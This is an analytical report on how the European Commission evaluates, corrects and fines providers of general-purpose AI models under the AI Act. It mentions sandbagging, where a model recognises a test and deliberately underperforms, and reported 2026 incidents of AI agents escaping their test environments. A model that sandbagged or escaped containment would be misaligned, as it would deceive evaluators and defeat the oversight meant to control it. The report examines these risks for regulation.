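Researchers usually call API access "black-box" because evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. This is enough to answer many questions. For example, if a model explains how to make a dangerous pathogen when asked, evaluators can identify the problem without access to its weights.

A reassuring result is harder to interpret. If evaluators ask a model to find security flaws in hospital software and it fails every time, the failure may have one of three causes, which look much the same from outside. The model may lack the ability. It may have the ability but refuse because of its safeguards, in which case the risk returns if someone gets around them or steals the model. Or it may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

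This has already limited real evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, described its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute cites this example and argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning.

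*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes several deeper levels of access. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internals. "White-box" access includes the weights, the architecture and all the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Evaluators can look for signs in the activations that the model has recognised a test. They can also train a copy of the model on the task to see whether a new ability appears. Neither method is conclusive, because researchers still can't reliably read a model's intentions from its activations.

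Some important evidence is outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls access to this evidence "outside-the-box". The evidence includes training data, source code, logs and "helpful-only" versions of the model, which the company has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. Comparing a helpful-only version with the public one helps to separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. Source code can show how the company filters requests before they reach the model.

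Access to the hosting infrastructure lets officials check whether they are testing the same version that customers use. They can also examine whether an intruder could steal the weights, which they cannot learn by prompting the model. For an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, access to the system's state lets evaluators pause the agent, see what it has stored in memory, and change something to see how it responds.

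Under Article 92, the Commission chooses what a company must share. Outside evaluators rarely get as much access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) found that their access was inconsistent, that they often couldn't verify what companies told them, and that they had days to do work that needed weeks. Companies had recently begun to share more, including the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but the companies still chose what to share.

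The Commission has good reason not to always demand the deepest access. The weights are a company's most valuable asset, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. A copy on a Commission server would give spies a second target. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any analysis they like on the model without copying its weights. The Procedural Regulation leaves room for this, since access to the weights doesn't have to include a copy of them.

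### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable logging of what officials do with the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the officials' questions, work out what they were looking for and adjust the model before the test ended. Uuk supported the power for this reason.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the provision on switching off logs. Companies use logs to detect intruders, and Article 55 requires them to protect their systemic-risk models against attack. The association added that switching off logs could also breach duties to data protection authorities or financial regulators. It suggested that the Commission rely instead on promises of confidentiality and on controlled environments where logging could continue.

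The Commission slightly narrowed its power over logging measures. The draft allowed it to have them disabled and removed, while the final text mentions only disabling them.

Both sides have a point, but the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 strengthens the industry's argument. The break-in began with a test, and a company that can't see what its model is doing during a test will struggle to notice if the model escapes. The Commission would do better to let the company record network traffic and security alerts while hiding the test questions and answers from it. The words "to the extent necessary" allow this, and arguably require it.

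### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It normally finds them through a public call, and it can keep a standing list to avoid a new selection each time. It can also hire experts through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

CCIA Europe objected to using panel members as evaluators, because someone who had warned the Office about a model might then have to evaluate it. It also argued that the Act doesn't task the panel with evaluations. The second argument is weak, since Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The impartiality concern is more reasonable, but the Commission can address it by appointing a member who didn't work on the alert.

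The experts must be independent of AI providers. To assess this, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The draft had fixed this period at 12 months, but the added words "at least" allow the Commission to look back further.

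A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. According to Uuk, the European Medicines Agency has stricter rules for its experts and excludes people who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He wanted the Commission to ban all current ties to model providers, including research funding and free computing, and to stop experts from taking jobs with providers for 12 months after their appointment. An expert hoping for such a job might otherwise write a lenient report.

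But he also proposed a transition until August 2028, during which past employment at a provider would not restrict anyone from doing evaluation work. This is sensible, because providers employ many of the people who know how to test these models. The final text contains neither the bans nor the transition, so the Commission has to decide case by case.

The Commission did accept two other suggestions from Uuk. Experts must now declare their interests in the same way as members of the scientific panel, and the Commission can end an appointment if an expert's independence is in serious doubt. However, the Procedural Regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the declarations.

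The experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security throughout their appointment. CCIA Europe had complained that the draft only required the Commission to "take into account" an expert's security. The final version requires it to "take into account and assess" that security, which is a modest improvement. It strengthens security more by making the experts subject to Article 78(2) of the Act, which requires effective cybersecurity and the deletion of data that is no longer needed.

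The association also wanted to prevent the same expert from testing competitors' models, because the expert might accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. The Commission must now consider an expert's previous appointments, but it can still appoint the same expert again. A ban on repeat appointments would quickly exhaust the supply of good evaluators.

Providers may submit reasoned observations if they think an expert lacks the necessary expertise or independence, a right the draft did not give them. A company may well know, for instance, that the expert once advised a competitor in a lawsuit. But the Commission may end the appointment on this basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the company right, and the evaluation continues while the Commission considers them. The clause on ending appointments mistakenly refers to the paragraph on data security,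 but a court would probably disregard the error.

### What the final rules leave open

The Procedural Regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation. The deadline in the access decision is for the provider to grant access, and the Commission decides separately how long its evaluators will have it. Uuk had asked for longer periods for systemic-risk models and a clear power to extend them. The Commission can probably include both in the conditions of access, but a provider could dispute an extension that the original decision didn't mention.

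Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test a model with and without its safeguards, but the final text doesn't mention this. If a company's employees can use a version without safeguards, the Commission can request the same access. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a company create such a version. Article 92 refers to access to the model "concerned", and a provider might argue that a specially trained variant is a different model.

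The Commission also does not have to publish what it finds. The institute had recommended publishing a summary, with trade secrets removed, so that the public and the European Parliament could judge how the Commission was using its powers. Under the rules as adopted, the Commission could find a serious problem and persuade the company to fix it without disclosing the problem or the fix.

### Contracts for outside help

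The Office's AI Safety unit is small, so it will depend on contractors for much of the technical work. In July 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance, with a deadline of 25 August and funding from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported the value as €9,080,000.

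The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five each deal with one type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- offensive hacking
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way a model interacts with society

The sixth pays for software and cloud support for testing AI agents. Given the incidents of 2026, it may be the most useful of them.

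For each type of risk, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how harm could happen and what level of ability would be worrying. They then adapt existing tests and develop new ones that only the Commission will have. Private tests are important because a model may have seen the public ones, with their answers, during training. The Office can also order more complex work, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

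FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the CBRN work under a three-year contract (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. SecureBio will contribute tests it has already developed, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and will measure how human experts perform on the same questions (SecureBio, 2026). Without that comparison, a score of 40% could mean that a model is useless or that it outperforms most virologists.

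Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had earlier helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, won work on sociotechnical risk. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for the manipulation lot. It is harder to establish who leads that lot or the lots for hacking, loss of control and agent software.

These contracts give the Office access to specialists it could not have recruited itself, and the tender notice lists work under Article 92 among the tasks they support. But if all six lots last three years, as the first does, the budget is only about €3 million a year, or an average of €500,000 per lot. That will pay for a few good tests on each subject, but not for a thorough evaluation of every new model from every leading company.

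If SaferAI tested a model, a company that disliked the result might also object that the tester was a campaigner. SaferAI backed the open letter calling for confident enforcement, and Article 68 requires experts to be objective as well as independent of providers. The objection would probably fail, since wanting the Commission to enforce a law doesn't show bias against a particular company. The Commission could still avoid the dispute by having another organisation run any formal evaluation.

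### Test environments and the Joint Research Centre

Dangerous models need to be tested in a secure environment. According to etailment, the Commission was working on its own secure test environments in September 2026 and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission did not say which models it would test there.

Under its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which the blog Breached.company (2026) dates to 7 July, the Commission plans to fund an EU evaluation capacity that covers cybersecurity. It should be operational in 2027 and support the Office's regulatory work. The blog says the capacity is meant to test models before they reach the European market. But the Act excludes most testing and development before release, so the Commission would probably need a company's consent to test a model that early.

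In the other project, the Joint Research Centre will work with ENISA to build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments. According to Breached.company, hospitals, banks and energy companies will use it to try out AI before they rely on it. The project may produce useful technology for the Office, but the platform is primarily a service for organisations that use AI.

The Centre's contribution to enforcement has so far been mostly scientific. Researchers from the Centre and the Office wrote a paper on proportionate evaluations. According to the European Commission's summary, the paper describes a trade-off between how much a test reveals and the time, data, computing power and sensitive access it requires. Weighing the two is a helpful way to plan an evaluation, and it would also help the Commission defend an access decision in court.

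The Office has some practical experience of testing. In 2025 it took part in an exercise on testing AI agents with other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The participants found that small changes in the design of a test can greatly affect the result, and a company would probably raise this point if the Commission published an unfavourable result for its model.

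The Office also has a Network of Evaluators, which consists of people and organisations that attended its workshops in December 2024 and April 2025 and agreed to join. In June 2026, through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), it invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications evaluators should have when providers hire them under the Code. The workshop expressly did not cover the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92, though they will often be the same people because the field is so small.

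By the end of 2026 the Commission could probably have run a competent API test on a subject its contractors had studied, such as biological risk. It could also have sent experts to work on a company's own computers. It almost certainly could not have examined a leading model's weights independently in a secure European facility.

### The attempt to get access to Claude Mythos

Before August 2026, the EU could only ask for access to a model. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations used it to repair their software before criminals could attack it. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* lists Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan among them. The UK AI Security Institute had evaluated the model before its release and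 was the only body outside the United States known to have access.

The EU wanted Mythos mainly for cyber defence. According to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the EU hoped to use the model to test its own networks and those of European banks, technology firms and critical infrastructure. The White House had already rejected, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations.

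OpenAI was quicker to cooperate than Anthropic. Sharecast News (2026) reported that on 11 May a Commission spokesman welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software flaws, while the Commission had held only four or five meetings with Anthropic. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that the Commission didn't yet know whether ENISA, the AI Office or DG CNECT would get the access. The distinction is strange because the Office is part of DG CNECT, but the uncertainty suggests that nobody had decided who in the EU should test such models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies volunteering access.

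Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco, and in late May Anthropic offered ENISA access to the model. The terms were not yet agreed, and the EU did not receive the model that spring. Mediafax reports that it was still unclear how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the model was running on them. The deal also needed approval from the US government, which had at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*.

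ENISA received access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. Selected partners had been using the model since June, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), and neither did the UK institute. By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's flagship model, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported.

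Article 92 would probably not have spared the EU these months of negotiation. It might have helped the Office study the risks of Mythos if Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market, which isn't certain because the model was available only to a small group of mostly American partners. But Article 92 only allows the Commission to evaluate models. It gives the Commission no power to obtain them for European banks that want to check their own software. It also wouldn't have removed the American restrictions. Anthropic might have had to choose between a fine in Europe and defying the White House, and it would probably have chosen the fine.

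### Whether an evaluation has begun

The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. ENISA's work on Mythos 5 doesn't appear to be one. The work came more than a month after the Commission gained its powers, but a spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and mentioned no formal decision.

The Commission could have started an evaluation without announcing it, because neither the Act nor the Procedural Regulation requires publication. However, the Office would have had to consult the Board, so representatives of 27 governments would have known, and the news would probably have leaked.

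The Office also had reason to wait before checking compliance. It was still sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, and it could not reasonably judge their answers insufficient before reading them. That reason did not apply to an investigation of systemic risk, which the Office could have opened in August. It probably held off because its test environments were unfinished and its contractors had been working for less than a year.

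## Corrective measures, interim orders and fines

When the Office finds a problem with a model, the Commission can require the provider to fix it, keep the model off the EU market or fine the provider. The AI Act covers corrective measures in Article 93 and fines in Article 101. The Procedural Regulation adds a power to issue urgent orders, though a court might well find that the Commission had no right to give itself that power.

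### The three kinds of measure

The European Commission's *Article 93* page contains the text as amended in July 2026. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, training summaries and authorised representatives
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level
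- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

"Request" is a mild word for this, because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out the measure.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the definitions are easy to apply to models. Withdrawing a model means stopping its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do both by switching off access from the EU. A company that has published its model's weights can delete the download page, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

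Article 93 sets no higher threshold for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model than for the other measures it lists. Wilson Sonsini describes these three as measures for serious cases, and the Commission would almost certainly treat them that way, since EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

The Commission must normally hear the provider before imposing a measure. The Act's text, as reproduced in *Article 94* of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide, gives providers the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs checks on products. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, explain how the company can challenge it, and allow at least ten working days for a response. If the case is urgent and affects health, safety or another public interest, the authority can act first and hear the company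 afterwards.

### The missing reference to Article 55

The provision that lets the Commission request compliance measures doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission could therefore use it to tell a provider to publish a missing training summary, but couldn't use it to make the provider test whether its most advanced model can sabotage a power grid.

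The Commission could try to enforce the testing duty in Article 55 through Article 53. The technical documentation that Article 53 requires for a systemic-risk model must describe the provider's evaluations and adversarial testing, so the Commission could demand a complete description. But a provider that had run no tests could comply by saying so. The Commission could also cite the general duty to cooperate in Article 53, but if that duty covered everything in Article 55, legislators would have had no reason to leave Article 55 out of the Commission's power to request compliance. Recital 164 supports a broader reading, since it would let the Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance with providers' obligations, but a recital can't add a power to an article.

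The Commission can request mitigation measures for systemic risks, but only after an evaluation, which takes time and may not reveal what went wrong. In the Hugging Face case, testing GPT-5.6 Sol would show that the model is good at hacking, which OpenAI already knew. The Commission would more likely be concerned about the environment that failed to contain the agents.

On the wording of Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model before asking for better safeguards, but not before restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. In a serious case, it could perhaps restrict a model until the provider has run a missing test. A court would probably accept this if the danger were real and urgent, but would be suspicious if the Commission seemed to be avoiding an evaluation it had time to carry out.

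The omission may be deliberate. Article 55 doesn't define how much mitigation is enough, and lawmakers may have wanted the Commission to gather technical evidence before telling providers how much they need. But this doesn't explain why the Commission can't order a provider to file a missing incident report, which is no more complicated than ordering a missing training summary. The EU left the wording unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

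The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the "relevant provisions" of the Act. The Future of Life Institute takes these to include Articles 53 and 55, and very probably the duties to notify the Commission, cooperate with it and appoint a representative. The Commission can therefore punish a breach of the systemic-risk duties more easily than it can order the provider to correct it.

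### How a promise becomes binding

The Commission can avoid much of this difficulty if the provider cooperates. Before requesting a measure, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider and explain its concerns. The provider of a systemic-risk model can then offer commitments to reduce the risk, for example by cutting off internet access during hacking tests and having staff watch the agents live. If the Commission is satisfied, it can, by decision, make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

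Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission makes a provider's commitments binding, so the Commission can obtain by agreement measures it couldn't yet order. For the provider, the case ends without a finding that it broke the law. This will probably be the usual outcome when a provider accepts that it has a problem.

The commitment procedure in Article 93 covers only systemic risks, so a company can't use it to settle a copyright dispute. A promise made in an ordinary compliance dialogue doesn't become binding. Article 93 also gives outsiders no role, whereas in competition cases the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and give others at least a month to comment. An independent researcher who knew that a proposed safeguard was easy to defeat might not hear of the proposal until after the Commission had closed the case.

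It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider simply for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to carry out a measure "requested" under Article 93, but providers offer commitments themselves. Competition law explicitly allows fines for breaking commitments, and in 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for breaking a commitment to offer users a choice of web browser. Under the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider breaks its commitments. It could then fine the provider for the original breach, but it would first have to prove that breach.

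### Interim orders

An ordinary case may take too long if a model is already causing harm, so Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These measures can include preventing a provider from making its model available on the market. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* shows that the March 2026 draft already provided for interim measures.

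Before issuing an interim order, the Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. For example, if a provider released a systemic-risk model without any risk assessment and criminals used it within days to shut down hospitals, the Commission could order the provider to block access from the EU while it investigated.

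An interim order requires a breach as well as danger. If the provider of the hypothetical model that broke into a hospital booking system had met its obligations, the Commission would instead have to use Article 93, which allows it to restrict a model without finding an infringement.

The Regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim order, whereas competition law requires a fixed period that the Commission can renew. The Regulation also provides for these orders only "before opening proceedings". Under a literal reading, the Commission would lose the power as soon as it opened a case, even if the danger became apparent a week later. This is probably careless drafting, since an emergency can be just as urgent after a case opens.

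Article 5(3) does not mention a hearing either. In competition law, a company normally has at least a week to respond before the Commission imposes interim measures, and the process can take much longer. EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU* describes a case opened in December 2025 because Meta had blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. The Commission sent Meta formal objections in February 2026 and further objections in April, and only then ordered it to restore access. A provider of a general-purpose AI model could rely on the hearing rights in Article 94, but these allow the Commission to act first in an emergency.

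### Whether the Commission could give itself this power

The AI Act doesn't explicitly give the Commission the power to issue interim orders to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission created the power in an implementing regulation, citing Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Article 92(6) doesn't support it, because that provision concerns how evaluations are conducted and experts are selected. Article 101(6) requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order to keep a model off the market doesn't safeguard the company that receives it, so the Commission would have to argue that the order is a "detailed arrangement".

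The case law makes it difficult to create interim powers through an implementing act. In a 2014 judgment on EURES, a European network of employment services, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not supplement or amend it. EU lawmakers also explicitly granted interim powers in the Digital Services Act, and could have copied that provision into Article 101 of the AI Act.

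The Commission's best precedent for interim measures is a 1980 case brought by Camera Care, a British retailer. Camera Care wanted the Commission to order a manufacturer to resume supplies while the Commission investigated a complaint. Competition law did not provide for interim measures at the time, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be effective. The measures had to be temporary and urgent, and the company subject to them kept its right to a hearing.

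A later case involving the carmaker Ford limits this argument. In 1984 the Court annulled an interim order because the Commission couldn't have imposed the same obligation in its final decision. Proceedings under Article 101 can only end in a fine, so an interim order in those proceedings shouldn't be able to ban a model. The Commission would have to reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that Article 5(3) only describes how it will do so in an emergency.

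Article 101(6) alone is probably not a sufficient basis for an interim order. The order would be much more likely to be upheld in court if the Commission also based it on Article 93, explained why the restriction was necessary, and gave the provider a hearing as soon as possible. But Article 5(3) would then add very little to the Commission's existing power.

The committee of member states that supported the Procedural Regulation can't enlarge the Commission's powers, although the Commission can cite its support. The deadline for challenging the Regulation directly passed in October 2026, but a provider that receives an interim order can still argue in its own case that Article 5(3) is unlawful.

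No EU court has ruled on whether Article 101(6) can support an interim order, and published legal opinion on the question is hard to find. The best-known responses to the draft are more general and do not settle it. CCIA Europe (2026) asked for stronger rights of defence and more legal certainty, and BSA (2026) also emphasised legal certainty. Uuk, by contrast, welcomed the draft for providing "much-needed legal certainty".

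### What the Commission can fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four kinds of conduct for which the Commission can fine a provider:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to answer a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

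In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Act doesn't define negligence, but the courts will probably ask what a careful provider would have known and done. A company can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what its agents were doing if it had the logs and never looked at them.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million.

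| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |

The fixed limit of €15 million can be severe for a small company. It equals 7.5% of turnover for a provider with a turnover of €200 million, and 75% for a start-up with €20 million. When national authorities fine small firms under other parts of the Act, the lower of the two limits applies. Article 101 has no such rule, so small developers have to rely on the requirement that fines be proportionate.

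For a large company, the maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, which the law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, interprets as the turnover of the whole corporate group. If a subsidiary with a turnover of €400 million belongs to a group with €40 billion, the maximum is €15 million on the narrow reading and €1.2 billion on the broad one. The broad reading is more sensible because a group could otherwise lower its maximum fine by releasing its models through a small subsidiary. EU competition law also uses group turnover.

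In competition law, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, not the one before the breach. If the same rule applies here, a long investigation could considerably raise the maximum fine for a growing company. For a company with a turnover of €4 billion, the maximum would initially be €120 million. If its turnover doubled every year, the maximum would be €960 million three years later.

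These figures are maximums. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in the Code of Practice. The Act doesn't specify how much these factors should affect the amount.

### From the opening of a case to the decision

A case that may end in a fine begins when the Commission opens proceedings. It can request information, test a model or ask for corrective measures before then, so it may already have completed much of its investigation.

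If the Commission still suspects a breach after investigating, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, counted from the next working day after the findings arrive. If they arrived on Friday 4 June 2027, the period would begin on Monday 7 June. The twenty-first day would be a Sunday, so the earliest possible deadline would be Monday 28 June. The provider can request an extension before the deadline expires, but it must give reasons.

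The provider's reply may be no longer than 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or a little under 40,000 words in total. Supporting evidence in annexes normally doesn't count. The time limit will cause more trouble than the page limit, because a company may have to repeat complicated tests to dispute the Commission's results. In competition cases, companies have at least four weeks to reply. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) described the defence rights in the draft as "tightly structured". The final Regulation doesn't give the provider a right to an oral hearing, which companies have in competition cases.

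The provider can ask to see the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not show it to the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from them. Access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission, the Board and the scientific panel, though the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove a breach.

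This protects trade secrets but causes a problem in highly technical cases. If the Commission relies on a competitor's tests to show that a safeguard was feasible, the provider's own engineers are best able to explain why it wouldn't work on their model, but they may see only a redacted version. The outside experts can read the full document but can't discuss the confidential parts with the engineers. The experts have one week after getting access to ask for a version the provider can read, and the Commission will grant this only if it is indispensable to the defence.

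After considering the reply, the Commission can impose a fine or close the case. If the case began with a complaint from a firm that builds on the model, that firm can comment before the Commission closes it. The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, the decision to close it relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

### Review by the EU courts

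A provider can challenge a fine in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Increases are rare in competition cases, so a provider that brings a challenge takes a small risk of paying more.

The courts can only decide whether a corrective measure or interim order is lawful. They can annul an order to withdraw a model, but can't replace it with an order to add a safeguard. The challenged order normally remains in force during the case. To have it suspended, the provider would have to show an arguable case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales usually don't meet that test, because a company can claim compensation later, but exclusion from the European market for two years might be enough.

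### How long the Commission has

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period starts when the infringement ends, so it hasn't started for a company that still has no summary of the content used to train a model it sells.

Suppose that a breach ends on 1 March 2027. The Commission would normally have until 1 March 2032. If it sends the provider a request for information about the breach on 1 June 2030, the five years start again and run until 1 June 2035. Opening proceedings, requesting access to a model or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue has the same effect. But the Commission can't extend the period forever by sending a letter every few years. The outer limit is twice the original period, which in this example is 1 March 2037. (The rule that periods start on the next working day could move these dates slightly.)

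Time spent in court doesn't count toward the outer limit. If a court took two years to annul a fine for a procedural error, the limit would move to 1 March 2039, which might give the Commission time to adopt a corrected decision. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and attempts to enforce payment restart that period.

These periods are long for a fast-moving industry. A fine in 2037 for a model released in 2026 would be legally possible but would do little for the people who had used it. The long periods do help a small office, which can finish one large case without running out of time to pursue the next.

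### Daily penalties

The limitation rules also mention periodic penalty payments, which are fines that accumulate each day a company fails to comply. Under the Digital Services Act, they can reach 5% of a platform's average daily turnover. They would be especially useful against a provider that refused to give the Commission access to its model.

Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only once, when it lists what the Commission must consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". It neither allows the Commission to impose them nor sets a daily maximum. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, which a passing reference does not provide. The Procedural Regulation can't create that power because it only implements the Act.

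The words about daily penalties are probably left over from other legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission* that the procedural rules would draw on precedents, and other EU laws on digital companies do allow such penalties. The Commission can still fine a provider for refusing access and consider how long the refusal lasted. If the provider keeps refusing, the Commission could probably make a new request and impose another fine, but this is much slower than a penalty that grows each day.

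### Whether the Commission has opened a case

By early December 2026 there was no public record of formal proceedings, corrective measures, interim orders or fines under these rules. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews reported in October consisted only of requests for information. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

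Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be a better argument than one based only on the duty to report incidents, because Article 55 expressly requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development. The exclusion for testing before release would still be an obstacle, except for models already on the market.

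A fine for the break-ins themselves would also be difficult to impose because they happened before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed, and the courts also apply this principle to competition fines. The Commission could argue that the duties had applied since August 2025 and that the companies had known since 2024 what the fines would be. But it promised to presume good faith from the Code's signatories during the duties' first year, which would weaken this argument.

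The Commission would take less legal risk by fining a company for something that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that still ignored the possibility of escape, or for an incomplete answer to one of its requests. If it mainly wants the companies to test their models more safely, binding commitments would avoid the problem altogether.

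## The dispute over the Office's independence

Critics worry about the AI Office's independence from three groups: the politicians who run the Commission, the companies the Office supervises, and foreign governments, especially that of the United States. A reform that protects the Office from one group may do little to protect it from the others. For example, an independent agency could fine a provider without any Commissioner's approval, but it would still depend on that provider for most of its information.

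### Commissioners with other goals

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national AI authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Act has no equivalent rule for the Office. The Office's proposals for fines go to the College of Commissioners, whose members also negotiate trade deals, support European industry and need national governments' votes to pass new laws and the EU budget.

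In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026) argue in detail against this arrangement. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who wanted at least 200 staff for the enforcement units, and Maria Koomen is an independent analyst of technology and democracy. They argue that an institution that proposes laws, enforces them, evaluates them and bargains with governments will sometimes be lenient with a company to protect one of its other goals. For instance, it might spare a national champion because it needs the support of the company's home country on the budget.

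National governments could plausibly try to influence the Office's enforcement. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models that the Act now regulates, and France in particular feared that they would harm Mistral AI. The Act included binding rules anyway, but the three governments would have the same motive to intervene if the Office opened a case against Mistral.

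Zenner and Koomen, however, overstate their case when they claim that no comparable duty of independence exists at EU level. The EU treaties forbid Commissioners to take instructions from any government, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles companies to impartial treatment. But these rules mainly protect the Commission from outside influence and do little to stop it from quietly weighing a fine against its own trade policy. Although a company can ask a court to review a fine, it is very hard for anyone to sue over the Commission's failure to impose one.

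For the same reason, evidence of political distortion is hard to find. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a paper from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, found no evidence so far that the Commission had incorrectly enforced the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant platforms such as Google Search. But the first enforcement powers for AI models were still months away, and there had been only three fines under the other two laws. Usually only the Commission and the company know enough to judge whether the Commission should have opened a case it didn't.

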